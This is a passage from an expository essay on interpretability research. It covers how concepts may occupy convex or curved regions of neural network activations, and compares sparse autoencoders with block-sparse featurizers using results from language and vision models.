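Even if the hypothesis is correct and concepts are convex tiles with exact boundaries, it may be impossible to recover the tiles from the activations of one layer. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, but it is also the sum of two triangles, one pointing up and the other down. The segments would represent three graded quantities, each with two extremes, while the triangles would represent two categories with three members each. A researcher who knew the hexagon's exact outline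 still couldn't tell which description was right. *Into the Rabbit Hull* shows that this problem is general, and suggests using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities.

### How sparse autoencoders cover a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses a similar model but allows the pieces to be curved. An activation is the sum of points from a few manifolds, such as a circle for the weekday and a surface for the colour. The word "manifold" has a strict mathematical meaning, but the paper describes its own use of the word as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

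Goodfire describes three ways an autoencoder could represent such a curve. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features represents the whole curve. For a circle around the origin, this takes at least three directions, for example 120° apart, because feature activations can't be negative. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve. If a circle had one feature for each day of the week, the Monday feature alone would miss a point halfway to Tuesday by 43% of the circle's radius. Dilution lies between the two, with many overlapping features and no small group that accounts for the curve.

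The researchers first tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Compact capture worked best when the autoencoder used about four features at a time. The shapes shattered when it used fewer and became diluted when it used many more.

They then trained five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a curve well took far more features than the curve had dimensions. For temperature, one feature fired for cold weather and another for extreme heat. For calendar years, some features encoded the decade and others fired on years with the same final digit. The region of a final-digit feature is split into separate pieces along the timeline, although the years form a continuous curve.

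A feature's region may therefore cover only part of a concept, much as several mixture components can divide a theme between them. Many ways of dividing a curve are equally good, which could explain why two autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different features. It could also explain why steering with one feature is often unreliable, since pushing an activation in a straight line moves it off the curve.

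To group the features that a concept had been split into, the researchers looked for features that directly affect each other's chances of firing. Features that make each other less likely to fire can also belong together, as "Monday" and "Tuesday" would if a circle of weekdays were split into separate features. This grouping worked better than Engels and colleagues' method of comparing decoder directions, but the comparison used only three features for each of three concepts. Applied without labels, the method recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and found a curve for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers regard it as a workaround until there are better designs.

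### Blocks of directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes the block-sparse featurizer, which gives each concept a block of several directions. The block's code is a vector whose entries can be positive or negative. In two of the three versions, only the *k* blocks with the longest codes stay active. The code's length measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block shows which variety is present (*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, 2026). For a tree, the position could give the size and season.

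The third version, Group Lasso, shortens every code by a fixed amount θ and sets codes shorter than θ to zero. With θ = 1, the code (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), while (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0).

A ReLU feature's region is a half-space, but a two-direction block in a plane can be active everywhere outside a disc. In the earlier example, four kinds of vehicle surround the birds at the origin, each 3 units away. No half-space or overlap of half-spaces could contain all the vehicles without also containing the birds, so ReLU features could cover the vehicles only in pieces, for instance with one feature for each kind. A single block with θ = 1.5 could cover all the vehicles and leave out the birds, because its region can have a hole in the middle.

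Fel and colleagues tested the designs on artificial sums of known shapes. The table shows how much of the variation in each shape's contribution each method recovered. A perfect score is 1, and the best achievable score was 0.99. SMixAE is another recent method whose units have several dimensions.

| Method | Original design | After changes by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | – |
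| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Top-K sparse autoencoder | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The block-sparse design's success is not surprising, because the data followed its assumptions. The mixture did worst because it models each activation as coming from one component, but these activations were sums of several shapes. It improved greatly when the researchers summed its components' contributions.

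The shapes in real activations are unknown, so the researchers compared description lengths for the vision model DINOv3. A description length is the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Choosing 10 three-direction blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, compared with about 239 for choosing 30 separate directions out of 3,000. But describing a position within a larger block takes more numbers, which eventually cancels the saving. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four directions.

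Blocks also used only about three dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available. This figure is the stable rank, which for centred data is the total variance divided by the variance along the direction of greatest variance. For example, variances of 4, 2 and 2 give a stable rank of 2.

From this, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most concepts in the vision models they studied have several dimensions. This conclusion seems too strong, because a block could contain three independent features that often occur together. Engels and colleagues would call such a block reducible, and applying their two measures would help to show which blocks are.

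Some individual blocks are more convincing. In the image model InceptionV1, each neuron or sparse-autoencoder feature responds to curved lines at a narrow range of angles, while one block covered the full 360°. As the line made one full turn, 59% of the block's variation went round a circle once, 18% went round twice and 12% three times. The orientations therefore form a closed loop that winds through at least six dimensions. In DINOv3, the strength of another block followed the amount of sunlight on twelve computer-generated objects, whatever the object was. Moving within blocks of the image generator SDXL produced different hats, pretzels and cups of coffee.

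None of this evidence comes from language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would need changes to work well for language, because representations of language may have a different structure.

### Curves without an inside

Suppose the weekdays lie exactly on a circle of radius 1. Membership is precise, because a point belongs to the concept if its distance from the centre is 1. But the set isn't convex, since the midpoint of any two days falls inside the circle. It also has no interior, so every point in it is a boundary point, and defining the concept by its boundary is the same as defining it by its points.

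Noise would spread the activations into a ring, say between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centre. The ring has an interior, but flat faces can't reproduce its curved inner edge. A convex piece that stays within the ring can touch that edge at only one point, because the midpoint between any two points on the edge lies in the hole. So no finite number of convex pieces can fill the ring exactly. The ring's width is also hard to interpret, because stretching one axis makes the ring wider in some places than in others.

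A concept's region may have no hole even if its activations form a ring. Engels and colleagues found that their circles also had a dimension for intensity, which made the whole shape more like a cone. If weekdays score higher than other words on that dimension, a half-space separates them from the other words. The region the model uses for "day of the week" could then be convex and still contain a ring of activations, just as one convex region can contain several separate clusters.

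Steering activations to the centre of the ring while keeping the intensity the same could distinguish these possibilities. If the hole is outside the concept, the model should stop treating the word as a day. If the concept is a half-space, the model should still treat the word as a day but favour no particular day. Engels and colleagues moved activations to the centre, but they recorded only which answer scored highest, which doesn't show whether the model still treated the word as a day.

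Calling a set of activations a region is informative only if the word implies something that could be false. Calling it a convex region implies that points between members are also members, and giving it a causal boundary implies that the output changes at the edge. Describing a concept as a thin curve implies neither, but it can imply other things. For example, if weekdays lie on a loop, an activation moving along it from Monday will reach Tuesday before Wednesday and return to Monday after Sunday. This is a substantial claim about the model, but calling the loop a region adds nothing to calling it a set. The word "region" is more useful for concepts that have an interior, such as a single day, which occupies a wedge.
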